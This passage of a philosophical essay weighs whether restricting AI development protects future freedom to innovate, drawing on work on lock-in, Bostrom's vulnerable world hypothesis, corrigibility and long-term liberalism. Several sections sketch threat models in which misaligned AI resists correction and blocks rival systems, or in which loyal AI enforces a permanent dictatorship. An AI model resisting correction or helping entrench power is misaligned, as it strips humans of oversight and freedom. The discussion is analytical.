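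Two publications from the research nonprofit Forethought add to this argument: *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, and *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that does every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. *AGI and Lock-in* claims that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, but it does not claim that anyone is likely to build one.

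They say a feature of the future locks in when uncertainty about how it will turn out falls sharply. In the urn, uncertainty falls gradually. At the start, every final share of red is equally likely, but once the urn holds 50 balls of each color, there is about a 95 percent chance that the final share will be between 40 and 60 percent. MacAskill prefers this definition to one that requires change to be impossible, because rulers who could change course may never want to. *What is lock-in?* reports a narrower definition from Riedel, which requires a singleton (a single decision-making power at the top of the world order) whose values never change.

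Finnveden and colleagues rely on three abilities that no earlier regime has had, one of which is copying goals exactly. Scribes and teachers introduce errors, but computers can store the same data many times and take a majority vote. If each of three copies had an independent 1 percent chance of a given error, the vote would be wrong about 0.03 percent of the time, and with five copies about 0.001 percent. Keeping the copies on different continents protects against a disaster that would destroy several at once. The institution could also store whole minds and ask them about cases the founders never considered. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American Constitution.

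AI systems could also enforce the goals without human cooperation. A dictator today needs soldiers, police and officials, any of whom may refuse an order or join a coup. Loyal AI systems could do all these jobs and watch the rest of the population. Finnveden and colleagues estimated in 2022 that about $10 an hour would rent chips with roughly the raw processing speed of a human brain, and they expected the price to fall.

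Finally, the institution would have no succession problem. Leaders die, and their heirs often want something different. An AI system doesn't age, and its operators can restart it from an old copy if its goals seem to have changed.

To last indefinitely, a regime also has to keep reducing its risk of falling. With a constant 1 percent risk each year, it has a 37 percent chance of lasting a century but only about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand years. MacAskill thinks rulers might reduce the risk in steps. If they are secure for 10 years, they can use that time to become secure for another 20, and then for 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the risk is 10 percent in the first period and halves in each later one, the regime has about an 81 percent chance of never falling. Nobody knows whether real rulers could keep halving the risk, and much of the disagreement about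 lock-in is over this question.

Even a permanent regime might leave inventors alone. Finnveden and colleagues think it might only have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or leaving for space without permission. They also suggest that a libertarian group might try to establish very long-lasting protections for individual freedom. But a regime afraid of any change in its values could halt technological progress altogether to avoid having to apply those values to unfamiliar cases. Premise 2 therefore depends on what the regime wants, or on what it has to forbid to stay in power, not only on how long it lasts.

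MacAskill guesses that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future could be. He attributes most of that to causes other than extinction or AI takeover. His estimate counts good outcomes that become secure as well as bad ones, so it isn't the probability that freedom ends. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a forum reply, calls his arguments "surprisingly robust" but expects many attempts to steer the outcome to have no effect.

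### Five ways to lose the freedom to innovate

Human extinction would be permanent without anyone having to enforce it, but it might not end innovation. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually rebuild civilization if most other mammals survived, and he gives roughly even odds that aliens would settle our part of the universe if nothing on Earth did. Both estimates are guesses, and they matter only to someone who values innovation regardless of who does it.

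Humans might instead survive but lose control to AI systems with other goals. The loss would be permanent if the systems were stronger than humans and resisted correction. Whatever their goals, they would have a reason to stop people from building a competing AI, and that alone would block much of what inventors might want to do. Solving alignment (making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend) would prevent this, but it would also give would-be dictators the obedient enforcers they need. Finnveden and colleagues think that building ever more capable AI without solving alignment would probably lead to rule by misaligned AI rather than a continuation of the world we know.

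A small group could also use AI to seize power. MacAskill thinks even a small lead could become decisive during an intelligence explosion. In the growth formula d*I*/d*t* = *cI*ᵏ, that happens when *k* is greater than 1, because the ratio between leader and follower then grows. The ratio stays the same if *k* equals 1 and shrinks if *k* is less than 1. So this danger is greatest under the same assumption that produces a runaway singularity.

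To make the seizure permanent, the group would have to replace human enforcers, eliminate outside rivals and solve the succession problem. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who lives indefinitely as software, with copies of himself in every important post. Such a ruler might design citizens who sincerely approve of him, and would then hardly need surveillance. He might encourage a lot of invention, but people would need his permission. MacAskill adds that a dictator could choose to give up power, so even this outcome might not last.

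People could also lose their influence gradually, without anyone seizing it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes two such scenarios and then criticizes them. In the first, by Kulveit and coauthors, AI replaces workers and economic decision-makers, AI-generated material transforms culture, and governments come to run efficiently without citizens' participation. In the second, by Kasirzadeh, many smaller harms accumulate until society collapses.

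The gradual loss would become permanent if nobody could reverse it alone without falling behind. A company that went back to human managers would lose customers to companies that didn't, and a country that did the same might become weaker than its neighbors. As in Arthur's market, each choice would be sensible given the choices others had already made. This would be a loss of freedom only if freedom includes ability.

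Jedlička objects that both scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. In his view, people would notice what was happening, argue about it and organize against it, as they have with earlier technologies. He is right that the scenarios include too little of this. But people resist by striking, voting and withholding money, and those powers weaken in the scenarios, so people would have to organize while they still had them. His historical examples make resistance likely, but we can't infer from them whether it would come soon enough.

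Jedlička also expects serious conflict before the most advanced AI arrives, because people will react to the prospect of it. That conflict, or a disaster such as an engineered pandemic, could lead to emergency rule. MacAskill notes that widespread surveillance would reduce real dangers but also help leaders keep power. Leaders could introduce it for good reasons and later be unwilling to give it up. Emergency rule would become permanent if the danger never passed, or if the rulers used the emergency to reach MacAskill's escape velocity. Restrictions on AI development might prevent such a disaster, but they too could outlast their purpose.

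### What has undone earlier attempts at permanence

Skeptics of lock-in can point to many regimes that failed to last. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish conquistadors and their local allies invaded it. But some suppression has had lasting effects. MacAskill describes how Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them, and the sect was gone from Europe by 1350. Invention is harder to eliminate than a creed, though, because people can start inventing again without having heard of earlier inventors.

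The record would be a poor guide if AI removed the causes of these failures. One cause is drift, the gradual change of a regime's values. The economist Bryan Caplan has argued that succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. However, Finnveden and colleagues also cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which found that dictators would stay in power only four years longer on average if nobody aged. If that is correct, most dictators lose power for reasons other than aging, and immortality alone would do little to prolong their rule.

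AI could probably eliminate copying errors, but values can also drift through learning. An AI system that runs a changing world has to absorb new facts, and if its values are mixed up with its other knowledge, as they seem to be in humans, the new facts may change them. Finnveden and colleagues say they are less certain about this part of their case. Frequent resets and supervision by older copies would help, and a regime could even forbid philosophical inquiry or new technology. But a regime that stops learning becomes weaker than any rival that continues, so such bans are safe only when there are no rivals.

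Rulers also make mistakes. Better forecasting would prevent many of them, but probably not a mistake in the regime's original goals, which it would copy as accurately as everything else. Such a mistake might not restore anyone's freedom, because a disastrous regime can still be stable. Finnveden and colleagues are most uncertain about cybersecurity, because a single attack could do more damage in a world where one system controls nearly everything.

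Some outside shocks are easier to deal with. An AI civilization with copies in many places and energy sources that don't depend on sunlight could survive most asteroids and volcanic eruptions. New inventions have upset established powers more often than natural disasters have, and they would stop doing so only when nothing important was left to invent or the regime banned them. Until then, AI would probably make such shocks more frequent. Finnveden and colleagues expect that people could experience a great deal of upheaval in a single year. The transition would endanger would-be permanent rulers too, but it would give everyone in power a strong reason to seek stability.

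Of the obstacles to lock-in, rivalry between countries may be the hardest to remove. Inventors who face a ban in one country can move to another, and a country that permits more innovation tends to grow stronger than one that permits less. Vinge's reason for thinking that prohibitions on AI would fail also suggests that a stagnant tyranny would fail if it had competitors. AI might end the rivalry if one power became dominant, or if several powers built AI systems to enforce a treaty that none of them could later break. MacAskill adds that if defense became much easier than attack, existing powers could last indefinitely without conquering each other. But defensive advantages have always been temporary so far, and some surviving powers might still allow free innovation.

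Rivalry between governments has kept any one of them from controlling everyone else, but it also drives the race that the restrictions are meant to slow. To cooperate closely enough to stop AI development everywhere, governments would have to suspend some of that rivalry. An innovator who fears lock-in therefore has reason to prefer restrictions that several independent powers can verify and enforce, even if a single world authority would enforce them more reliably.

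## What the world after a singularity would have to be like

Suppose the transition goes well, so that humans survive it and no ruler or machine takes power for good. The argument's third premise says that the world would then no longer need tight controls. Anyone who accepts restrictions for the sake of later innovation is relying on this, and it requires at least four things to be true afterwards:

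- Humans, or whichever beings count, still make choices that matter.
- No singleton forbids people to experiment.
- Defense against dangerous inventions is cheap enough to make permanent surveillance unnecessary.
- Freedom to innovate still means something when machines do most of the inventing.

Vinge considered this period the hardest to foresee, so nobody can show that all four conditions will hold. But people can work out what each condition requires and whether restricting AI beforehand would make it more likely.

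### The urn of inventions

Easy defense is the condition that people can do least about, because it depends on what is physically possible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, gray ones are mixed blessings or moderately harmful, and a black ball is an invention that by default destroys the civilization that makes it. Bostrom thinks people have avoided drawing a black ball through luck rather than careful policy. If they do draw one, they cannot un-invent it.

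Bostrom's main example starts from the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough. A government could have closed every physics department, but the dismissed physicists would have wondered why, and some would have guessed the reason. It could have confiscated glass and batteries, but people would have hidden some. In the more hopeful version of the story, many cities are destroyed and the survivors live without electricity or glass, under constant surveillance.

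Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, no institution reliably solves global coordination problems, and human motives vary so much that a few people would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them too. Devastation means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

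Permanent surveillance of everyone is mainly a response to black balls that let individuals or small groups cause mass destruction. If a new weapon instead gave a great advantage to whichever state struck first, the remedy would be a way to enforce agreements between states. If billions of people each did a little damage, as with a much worse form of global warming, governments could usually punish offenders afterwards. Surveillance would not prevent people from destroying the world with an experiment that everyone wrongly believed to be safe.

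Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city if it were easy, whatever the punishment. In a world of 8 billion, that is over 8,000 people. If a single person could destroy civilization, the share of people willing to do it would have to be below about one in 76 billion to give a 90 percent chance that nobody was willing. Persuasion and education can't reduce the share that far. After a singularity there may also be far more than 8 billion capable minds, since people can copy AI systems. Alignment might make those minds much more peaceful than humans, but an obedient system would be dangerous if any of the 8,000 controlled it.

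Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI analyzes the recordings as they arrive, and officers intervene when something looks suspicious. He estimates that it would cost $140 per person per year, which is less than 1 percent of world output. He doesn't say that anyone should build it, and he leaves open whether its advantages outweigh its drawbacks.

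This creates a dilemma for the third premise. Governments can keep their promise to lift the controls if advanced technology eventually removes the danger, but not if dangerous inventions keep appearing.

Permanent controls would leave inventors some freedom, but only for as long as the people who ran the system chose to allow it. Bostrom's controls target acts that nearly everyone strongly opposes, and he thinks that surveillance and effective global governance together would make it safe to continue research. Someone wearing a camera could still design a new engine without a license. But when a discovery is itself the danger, as in the Szilard story, monitors would have to judge in advance what the research will find and stop it before it succeeds. Bostrom also admits that people who know they are being recorded may become blandly conventional, and that a captured world government might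 never allow anyone to try an alternative.

### Technological maturity

A vulnerability created by a technology can later close. In the Szilard story, the danger would end once people could affordably stop nuclear explosions from doing unacceptable damage. At technological maturity, a civilization has acquired nearly all the capabilities it could feasibly have, so almost no surprising inventions would remain. If it also had good defenses, it could dismantle its emergency controls.

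This way out of the dilemma depends on defense eventually gaining the advantage over destruction. Bostrom allows that destruction might keep the advantage even at technological maturity, and that protection against nuclear weapons may be impossible. People would also have to survive until maturity, and whoever ran the controls in the meantime would have to give them up.

It is also unclear how anyone would know that no dangerous inventions remained. Suppose people have drawn 1,000 safe balls from the urn of possible inventions and know nothing else about its contents. If they began by treating every possible proportion of black balls as equally likely, the chance that the next 1,000 draws are also safe is 1,001/2,001, or about 50 percent. A long safe record is therefore weak evidence that an equally long period ahead will be safe. A mature civilization would need a scientific understanding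 of what remains possible, which no society has ever had.

Maturity could also defeat the purpose of the restrictions. If dangerous inventions stop because all important inventions have stopped, people are free to innovate but have little left to discover. *Liberalism Forever* (2026), by the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib, discusses the opposite possibility. It cites Michael Nielsen's view that discovering a field's fundamental laws may begin an explosion of innovation, as computer science grew out of the mathematical definition of computation. But if people never run out of new ideas, they may also keep finding dangerous ones.

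The third premise is most plausible if the ways of causing mass destruction are limited while useful inventions are not. People might understand every physical means of killing millions and still have endless machines and medicines to design, just as chess players know all the rules and still find new games. Defenses would then have to work against whole classes of attack. Unlike a vaccine against particular viruses, a good air filter stops even airborne viruses that nobody has made yet.

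A restriction on AI can't change whether defense eventually wins, but it can change the order in which inventions arrive. Bostrom uses "differential technological development" to mean deliberately slowing dangerous inventions and speeding up protective ones. A pause on all advanced AI would also delay the protective research that AI could do, and some people think faster progress finds antidotes sooner. Bostrom thinks buying a little time can help, but he warns that differential development alone doesn't solve vulnerabilities that persist over long periods. He doesn't want to stop technology altogether, since he would count permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe.

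### An aligned superintelligence as guardian

A superintelligence might make defense easy. In the most attractive version, an aligned system would prevent mass killing and violent takeovers and would otherwise leave each person a protected sphere of freedom. It would be a singleton, or close to one, but would forbid very little. It would still have to monitor people, though perhaps no human would see the recordings.

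Much depends on who sets the limits of that sphere. Even a benevolent guardian would have to prevent people from building a rival, which might rule out most independent research into advanced AI and perhaps a lot of work on chips and security.

The writer Michael Dickens, in *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems*, doubts that things would get even this far. He argues that an aligned superintelligence must either have locked-in values or be corrigible, meaning that it obeys its masters and lets them change its goals. If its values are locked in, people have to solve moral philosophy before they build it, because they can't correct a mistake later. If it is corrigible, the first person to control it could use it to take over the world. Giving everyone access would avoid that, but would also give enormous power to people who want to do harm. Dickens expects that by "strong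 default" superintelligence will end liberal democracy and leave a small group of company or government leaders in control.

A commenter replied that a superintelligence that shared a person's values would solve all these problems from that person's point of view. If the person disliked concentrated power, for example, the system would spread it out. That would leave a political struggle over whose values the system is given. Dickens agreed that this was a solution in principle, but he saw almost no chance that good people would win, because such struggles favor those who want power most.

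Dickens grants that there might be a middle ground between his two kinds of system. Developers could fix a few rules, such as a ban on helping anyone seize power, and leave the rest open to correction. They could also require several independent parties to approve any change. Bostrom similarly suggests a surveillance system that would work only with the permission of multiple stakeholders. Such designs would have to withstand pressure from the people who own the machines, and Dickens thinks nothing resembling a solution is close.

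Dickens wants a pause because it gives people more time to work on all of these problems at once. That is a good reason to expect a restriction to help humans keep making choices, but only if they use the time well. If a laboratory spent ten years perfecting an AI system's obedience while nobody worked out whom it should obey, a takeover would become easier. Dickens is not certain that campaigning for a pause is the best use of effort, and he considers the difficulty of achieving one the strongest objection.

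### Whether a leading power can bind itself

Even well-meaning leaders would have trouble proving that they would leave other countries alone. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Liam Patell and Guest (2026) ask whether the United States could credibly promise not to "trample" other countries (threaten their survival) after AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage. They define this advantage as the ability to secure its preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. They aren't sure such an advantage is technically possible, but fear of it might lead rivals to start a war to prevent it.

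The promise could fail because incentives that seem large today may look trivial to a country that has become vastly more powerful, and because leaders may change their minds or be replaced. A simple version of Patell and Guest's model shows why an expensive gesture doesn't help. Suppose a preventive war would cost the leading country 10, and domination would be worth 100 to an aggressive government but nothing to a restrained one. The government can spend money now to show its good intentions and avoid the war. A restrained government would spend up to 10, while an aggressive one would spend up to 110 because it would avoid the war and later gain 100. An aggressive government will therefore make any gesture that a restrained one is willing to make, so rivals learn nothing from it.

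A penalty for breaking the promise works better, because it falls only on a government that breaks it. In this example the penalty must be at least 100. The difficulty is finding someone who can impose it on a country that dominates everyone else. Patell and Guest suggest keeping many of the country's AI chips abroad, where the host country could destroy them after an attack. But the dominant country might seize the chips first, or be so rich by then that it could do without them.

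The strongest option would be a technical guarantee that American AI systems could not or would not help with trampling. Nobody yet knows how to make AI systems refuse requests reliably. Rivals would have to verify that the systems they know about are safe and that no secret ones exist. Because general scientific progress can produce weapons, the guarantee would also have to cover ordinary research, which could prevent AI from doing a lot of beneficial work. Each system would also have to refuse to help build a successor without the same guarantee. That could lock in bad principles as easily as good ones, and it would prevent people from correcting mistakes in the systems' goals.

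Patell and Guest conclude that a credible promise is hard to make if rivals are certain that the United States will gain such an advantage and wants to use it. If rivals are unsure, as they realistically would be, modest measures may be enough, and the promise may have to hold only until others catch up.

The third premise requires much more than this. Rivals only have to trust the promise enough not to start a war, but innovators need the leading power to keep it. The promise also protects countries rather than people, so even if the United States respected a country's sovereignty, that country's government could still ban experiments at home. A restriction beforehand could give governments time to develop ways of verifying each other's systems. If it bound every leading developer, it might also prevent anyone from gaining a decisive advantage while it lasted, so no one would have to rely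 on a promise. But the race could start again as soon as the restriction ended.

### A long reflection or a continued liberal order

Toby Ord and William MacAskill propose a "long reflection" in which humanity, once safe from catastrophe, would debate what a good society is before taking irreversible steps. MacAskill thinks it would be worth spending many centuries on this before locking in any values or spreading to other stars. The idea appeals to anyone who fears a permanent mistake. It resembles a temporary restriction, though it would last much longer.

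Goldstein and Salib argue that the long reflection sounds liberal but could be illiberal in practice. Free societies grow, and growth changes them. At 3 percent a year, an economy becomes about 370 times larger in 200 years. If people are supposed to finish reflecting before such a change, somebody has to hold back even modest growth, and they wonder whether this would mean banning AI development and space settlement. If reflection means only that free people keep debating and revising their values, liberal societies have done this for centuries, and it is unclear what the proposal adds.

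A supporter could answer that the long reflection should postpone only a few irreversible steps and leave ordinary innovation alone. This avoids the objection about growth, but somebody would still have to decide which steps are irreversible. If Bostrom is right that people can never un-invent anything, every published invention is irreversible in one sense. An authority that applied the rule literally would therefore stop all innovation, but a looser reading might let through the step that mattered. Dickens adds that a reflection held after superintelligence arrives would first need impartial governance to prevent anyone from taking it over, so the reflection can't be the way to establish that governance.

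People could instead ask a superintelligence to do the reflecting, and it could perhaps complete millions of years of thought in an hour. Goldstein and Salib ask what would happen if its conclusions were very different from human beliefs. Forcing people to obey would be illiberal. If the system could only argue its case in public, it might not persuade many people.

Goldstein and Salib would rather keep markets and democracy, with large reforms, into the far future. They call this long-term liberalism. Schmidt uses the same name for his view about the freedom of future people, but theirs is a claim about which institutions work best. They compare the present with the industrial revolution. Marx saw real dangers in it but was wrong about where they would lead, because he didn't foresee how trade, elections and the welfare state would change the outcome. Rockefeller's early dominance in oil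 also didn't last. They think democracy's ability to correct mistakes will matter even more in the future, when people will know less about which policies work and bad rulers might live for a very long time. Voters can correct mistakes without knowing the best policy, because they only need to notice that things are going badly and remove the government.

This looks like the best of the four futures for innovators, since nobody needs permission for new ideas and no single authority can close every route. The main dispute with Dickens is whether such an order would survive superintelligence. Goldstein and Salib point out that predictions of lock-in usually assume an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance. No such institution has ever existed, and they see no obvious way for one to emerge if AGI appears in liberal democracies. Dickens would presumably answer that superintelligence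 has no precedent either, so the past may be a poor guide.

The speed of the transition probably matters more here than the historical record. American courts broke up Standard Oil in 1911, 41 years after its founding. Elections, lawsuits and competitors can stop a company that takes decades to become dominant, but probably not one that does so in a few weeks. Goldstein and Salib are therefore more likely to be right if the transition is slow, and Dickens if it is fast. A restriction that slowed the transition would help the institutions that Goldstein and Salib trust, though they don't make this argument.

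The restriction would also give people time for the reforms that Goldstein and Salib consider necessary. If every AI system had a vote, anyone who could afford enough computing power could create enough loyal voters to win an election. Goldstein and Salib suggest limiting AI systems' share of the vote or how fast they can reproduce, and writing many such rules into constitutions. Those rules would be much harder to pass once AI systems could vote.

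A liberal democracy could still choose permanent controls. Goldstein and Salib mention Bostrom's hypothesis as a reason rulers may have more to fear from well-armed citizens, which would make democratic compromise more valuable. But citizens with such weapons also threaten one another. Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few great cities the public would strongly support measures as harsh as jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Voters can repeal such measures through elections, but they will do so only if they feel safe without them, so even the liberal future needs cheap defense.

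### If only machines can do research

A world could seem to meet the first three conditions and still leave people unable to contribute usefully to science. Humans in this world vote and own property, no singleton rules them, and good defenses have made surveillance unnecessary. The law permits all research, but science has become so difficult that only AI systems can do it.

Humans in this world would have lost the ability to innovate, even though it would be completely free if freedom meant only having permission. It may still be full of free innovators if AI systems count, since Goldstein and Salib imagine systems with their own goals and legal rights.

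Goldstein and Salib see some hope for human workers in comparative advantage, the principle that trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can test 100 drugs or design 1,000 circuits, while a person can test one drug or design two circuits. For each drug tested, the system gives up ten circuit designs and the person gives up only two, so both sides gain if the person tests drugs and the system designs circuits. Goldstein and Salib add that human wages could still fall if AI systems needed the same scarce resources that keep people alive, or if communicating with humans became too costly.

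The principle of comparative advantage doesn't help in this case, because people who can't do any useful research have no comparative advantage in it. They might find well-paid jobs elsewhere, but they would not be researchers. Goldstein and Salib also think there would be an economic incentive to enhance human abilities, but, like Kurzweil's merger, enhancement would help only the people who could afford it and wanted it.

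Humans could still innovate by deciding what the machines should work on, just as an architect gets credit for a building without laying the bricks. If anyone could ask an AI system to pursue an idea that experts considered foolish, much of what Thierer and More value would survive. Each person would need enough computing power to have a project carried out, as well as legal permission. Goldstein and Salib argue that voters would demand redistribution if AI displaced human labor on a large scale, and that people with money to spend would continue to shape what the economy produces. But a customer choosing among finished products has much less influence on invention than someone who can start a project.

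Letting everyone direct a superhuman researcher also brings back the danger that Bostrom describes, because some people would ask for weapons. If defenses couldn't stop every weapon the researcher might design, the AI systems would have to refuse some requests. Their refusals would limit what people could invent, even though the law permitted everything. An inventor they refused would be no better off than one turned down by a licensing office, and might not be able to appeal. People's freedom to innovate would depend on how many requests the systems refused, who wrote the rules for refusing, and whether anyone could change them.

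Restricting AI before a singularity could give people time to argue about those rules and to spread ownership of the machines, but it would not make humans better at research that is beyond them. Human scientists would keep making important discoveries during the restriction and gradually stop after it ended. People who value the ability to innovate, and don't think directing machines is a good enough substitute, therefore have a reason to want a permanent restriction, or to prefer Aguirre's plan to stop at Tool AI.

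## May present people be restricted for the sake of future freedom?

The people who live under a restriction on AI may not be the ones who benefit from it. A researcher who is 60 when a ten-year pause begins may lose the rest of her career, while most of the people whose freedom the pause protects do not exist yet. The argument's fourth premise is that governments may ask this of her. Forecasts cannot settle whether that is permissible, but they greatly affect how hard the premise is to defend.

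### Freedom as open options

Several philosophers have seen a conflict between liberalism and duties to later generations, because protecting the climate means taking away options such as cheap meat and gas-guzzling cars. Schmidt (2023) replies in *The freedom of future people* that this view overlooks later generations' own freedom. (PhilPeople lists the article as published in *Philosophy and Public Affairs* in 2025.) He points to a 2021 ruling in which Germany's Constitutional Court struck down part of a climate law for postponing too much of the emissions cuts. The court reasoned that the constitution protects freedom over time. But the people who brought the case were alive, so the ruling gives weaker support to restricting people on behalf of the unborn.

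Schmidt uses "freedom" to mean open options. He thinks a person is free to do something only if she is able to do it, and not merely if nobody interferes. Most of his reasoning also works for readers who care only about interference, so it covers freedom to innovate both as permission and as ability. A person's overall freedom depends on the number and quality of her options, so two wine cellars give her more freedom than two bottles.

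Options, like money, help people get what they want even if nobody knows yet what that will be. Future people will probably want to live very differently from us, so it is safer to leave them options than to choose for them. Schmidt adds that experiments are worth more over longer periods, since more people can use the results. He offers this as a reason to care about future freedom, but it also counts against restricting AI, because restrictions would stop developers from running experiments this decade that later generations would have built on.

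A government can promote freedom by bringing about as much of it as possible, or respect it by leaving people alone to pursue their own ends. If it closes one laboratory so that two others can open, it promotes freedom without respecting the freedom of the first laboratory's owner. Schmidt includes both promotion and respect in his account. He ranks outcomes by how well they promote freedom, giving extra weight to people who have little freedom. In his model, respect requires enough freedom for everyone, now and later, and rules out severe, unjustified reductions. The owners of an AI company would stay far above any plausible minimum of freedom during a pause, so on this account a government would mainly have to justify the pause.

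Schmidt concludes in favor of long-term liberalism, the view that freedom should be a central goal when people design institutions, policies and social norms, and that they should often pay particular attention to people's freedom in the distant future. The view permits some restrictions now, and climate policy is the main example. Schmidt doesn't propose limits on AI development, but he counts AI takeover and a dictatorship that uses AI to entrench itself among the bad futures for freedom. He also thinks AI could vastly increase freedom if people develop and use it well.

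The difference between promoting and respecting freedom matters when the danger is extinction. If the aim is to promote freedom, extinction is a disaster because it prevents all the freedom later people would have had. But Schmidt assumes that respecting freedom does not require anyone to bring free people into existence. On that view, causing extinction wrongs the people who die and hardly anyone else, whereas a permanent dictatorship wrongs every generation that lives under it. Someone who accepts premise 4 out of respect for future people therefore has more reason, for their sake, to guard against tyranny than extinction.

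### Whether the numbers would justify anything

If future freedom counts, there may be so much of it that it outweighs everything else. Schmidt and Barrett's *Longtermist Political Philosophy* (2023) cites an estimate of 10¹⁴ future people if humanity stays on Earth, or about 10,000 for each person alive today. Estimates that include space settlement or digital minds go as high as 10⁴⁵. Suppose everyone's freedom counts equally. Then even on the lowest of these estimates, a government's taking away all the freedom of everyone now living would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of a free future by more than 0.01 percentage points. A theory meant to defend liberty would therefore approve almost any interference with it, a problem Schmidt calls the Swamping Objection.

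Schmidt mentions three ways to limit the weight given to the distant future: treating it as one priority among several, counting only the next few thousand years, or adopting rules that protect the living however many future people there may be. But he accepts that even a modest version of concern for the far future might seem to give it too much weight.

The philosopher Giacomo Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, argues that future people already have rights against us, but weaker ones than living people have. They have rights because they are likely enough to exist that we ought to take them into account. He thinks their rights are weaker since we care about "expected persons" only because we care about persons, and the source of a thing's value is worth more than the thing itself. On this view, the living may not ruin the climate for trivial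 benefits. But when the interests at stake are equally serious, as when the same money could feed people who are chronically hungry today, the living come first. By this standard, future people's basic liberties would outweigh a firm's interest in selling a slightly better chatbot, but might not outweigh a patient's interest in staying alive.

The claim about value is doubtful. A meal voucher is valuable only because of the meal, but if the restaurant is certain to honor it, the voucher is worth as much as the meal to a hungry person. Giving future people weaker rights also doesn't, by itself, stop their claims from swamping those of the living. If a future person's claim had a hundredth of the weight of a living person's, 10,000 such claims would still outweigh one living person's claim by a hundred to one. Protecting the living also requires some limit on adding claims together.

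A ten-year pause would also change who meets whom, and therefore who is born, so few people in the distant future could complain that they themselves would have been freer under another policy. Floris answers that we owe respect to future people, whoever they turn out to be.

### Whether freedom now leads to freedom later

Schmidt relies mainly on two predictions that the conflict will seldom arise. According to General Convergence, people who want good long-term outcomes for freedom usually have strong reasons to protect freedom in the near term as well. One reason is that path dependence preserves unfree institutions as well as free ones, and unfree ones can also reinforce themselves. Schmidt and Barrett give the example of a small elite that exploits an economy, uses its wealth to capture the government, and then uses the government to exploit the economy further. Schmidt therefore expects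 an "autocratic detour", such as a few years of dictatorship on the way to a free communist society, to be a poor route to freedom.

This counts against broad restrictions on AI. People would come to depend on an agency that could stop research anywhere in the world, as they do on a licensing law, and the agency would have far more power to protect itself. Schmidt cites Bryan Caplan's worry that centralizing political power globally makes permanent totalitarianism more likely. *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, reports that MacAskill also sees a world government as a possible form of lock-in. The prediction is a weaker argument against narrow restrictions. Free countries have licensed medicines for decades without becoming dictatorships, although they still license them today.

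Risk Convergence is the prediction that most measures against catastrophic risk also preserve or increase freedom in the near term. Schmidt argues that catastrophes take away freedom as well as lives, as COVID-19 did through lockdowns and poverty. Catastrophes could also happen soon, and some measures against them are cheap. He cites Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe this century. He also draws on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's argument that many projects, such as fundamental research, would lose much of their point if humanity were about to die out. If so, making survival more likely improves the options people already have.

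Maria Paola Ferretti (2016) gives a further reason in *Risk imposition and freedom*, where she argues that imposing a risk on someone reduces that person's overall freedom even if the harm never happens. Schmidt imagines a man whose partner has resolved to play Russian roulette on him while he sleeps at some point this year. Every plan he makes for next year is less likely to succeed, so he is less free, even if he survives and never finds out.

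Ferretti's claim lets us compare a risk with a restriction. Suppose a woman has 50 years left to live, and a careless AI project exposes her to a one-time 1 percent chance of dying now. In expectation, she loses half a year's worth of options. A ten-year restriction that removed the danger would leave her better off if it took away less than 5 percent of her options during those years. If it lasted for the rest of her life, it would have to take away less than 1 percent. A restriction can therefore increase a person's own freedom, even if we set aside future generations, but it has to work, and it can meet this condition much more easily if it is temporary.

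Maffettone and Muldoon (2020), in *On the Normative Relevance of Systemic Risk*, argue that a society stagnates when it exposes people to too little of the risk they cannot hedge against, because new firms and methods no longer displace old ones. Innovators have good reason to agree, but this argument, like the case for trial and error, doesn't extend to permanent losses.

So General Convergence counts against broad restrictions on AI, and Risk Convergence counts in favor of some restrictions. Choosing between them requires comparing two chances of permanent loss. Let *r* be the amount by which a restriction lowers the chance that people permanently lose their freedom to AI. Let *q* be the chance that the restriction never ends, and *s* the share of people's freedom it would take if it didn't. Future people gain on average if *r* is greater than *q* × *s*. Suppose a restriction lowers the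 danger from 10 percent to 7 percent, a gain of 3 percentage points, and has a 10 percent chance of becoming permanent. If it is a license that takes 5 percent of people's freedom, the expected loss is only 0.5 points. If it is a system of control that takes 60 percent, the expected loss is 6 points, and the restriction does more harm than good.

The number of future people multiplies both sides of this comparison. A ruler therefore cannot cite trillions of future people to justify controls that might outlive him, because those same people would have to live under them. This answers much of the swamping objection, but when *r* really is greater than *q* × *s*, the number of future people still makes any harm to living people look negligible. Schmidt has argued that such cases are rare, and advocates of restricting AI claim to have found one. Schmidt offers no firm rule about what governments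 may do to people when one arises.

### Rights and the duty to insure

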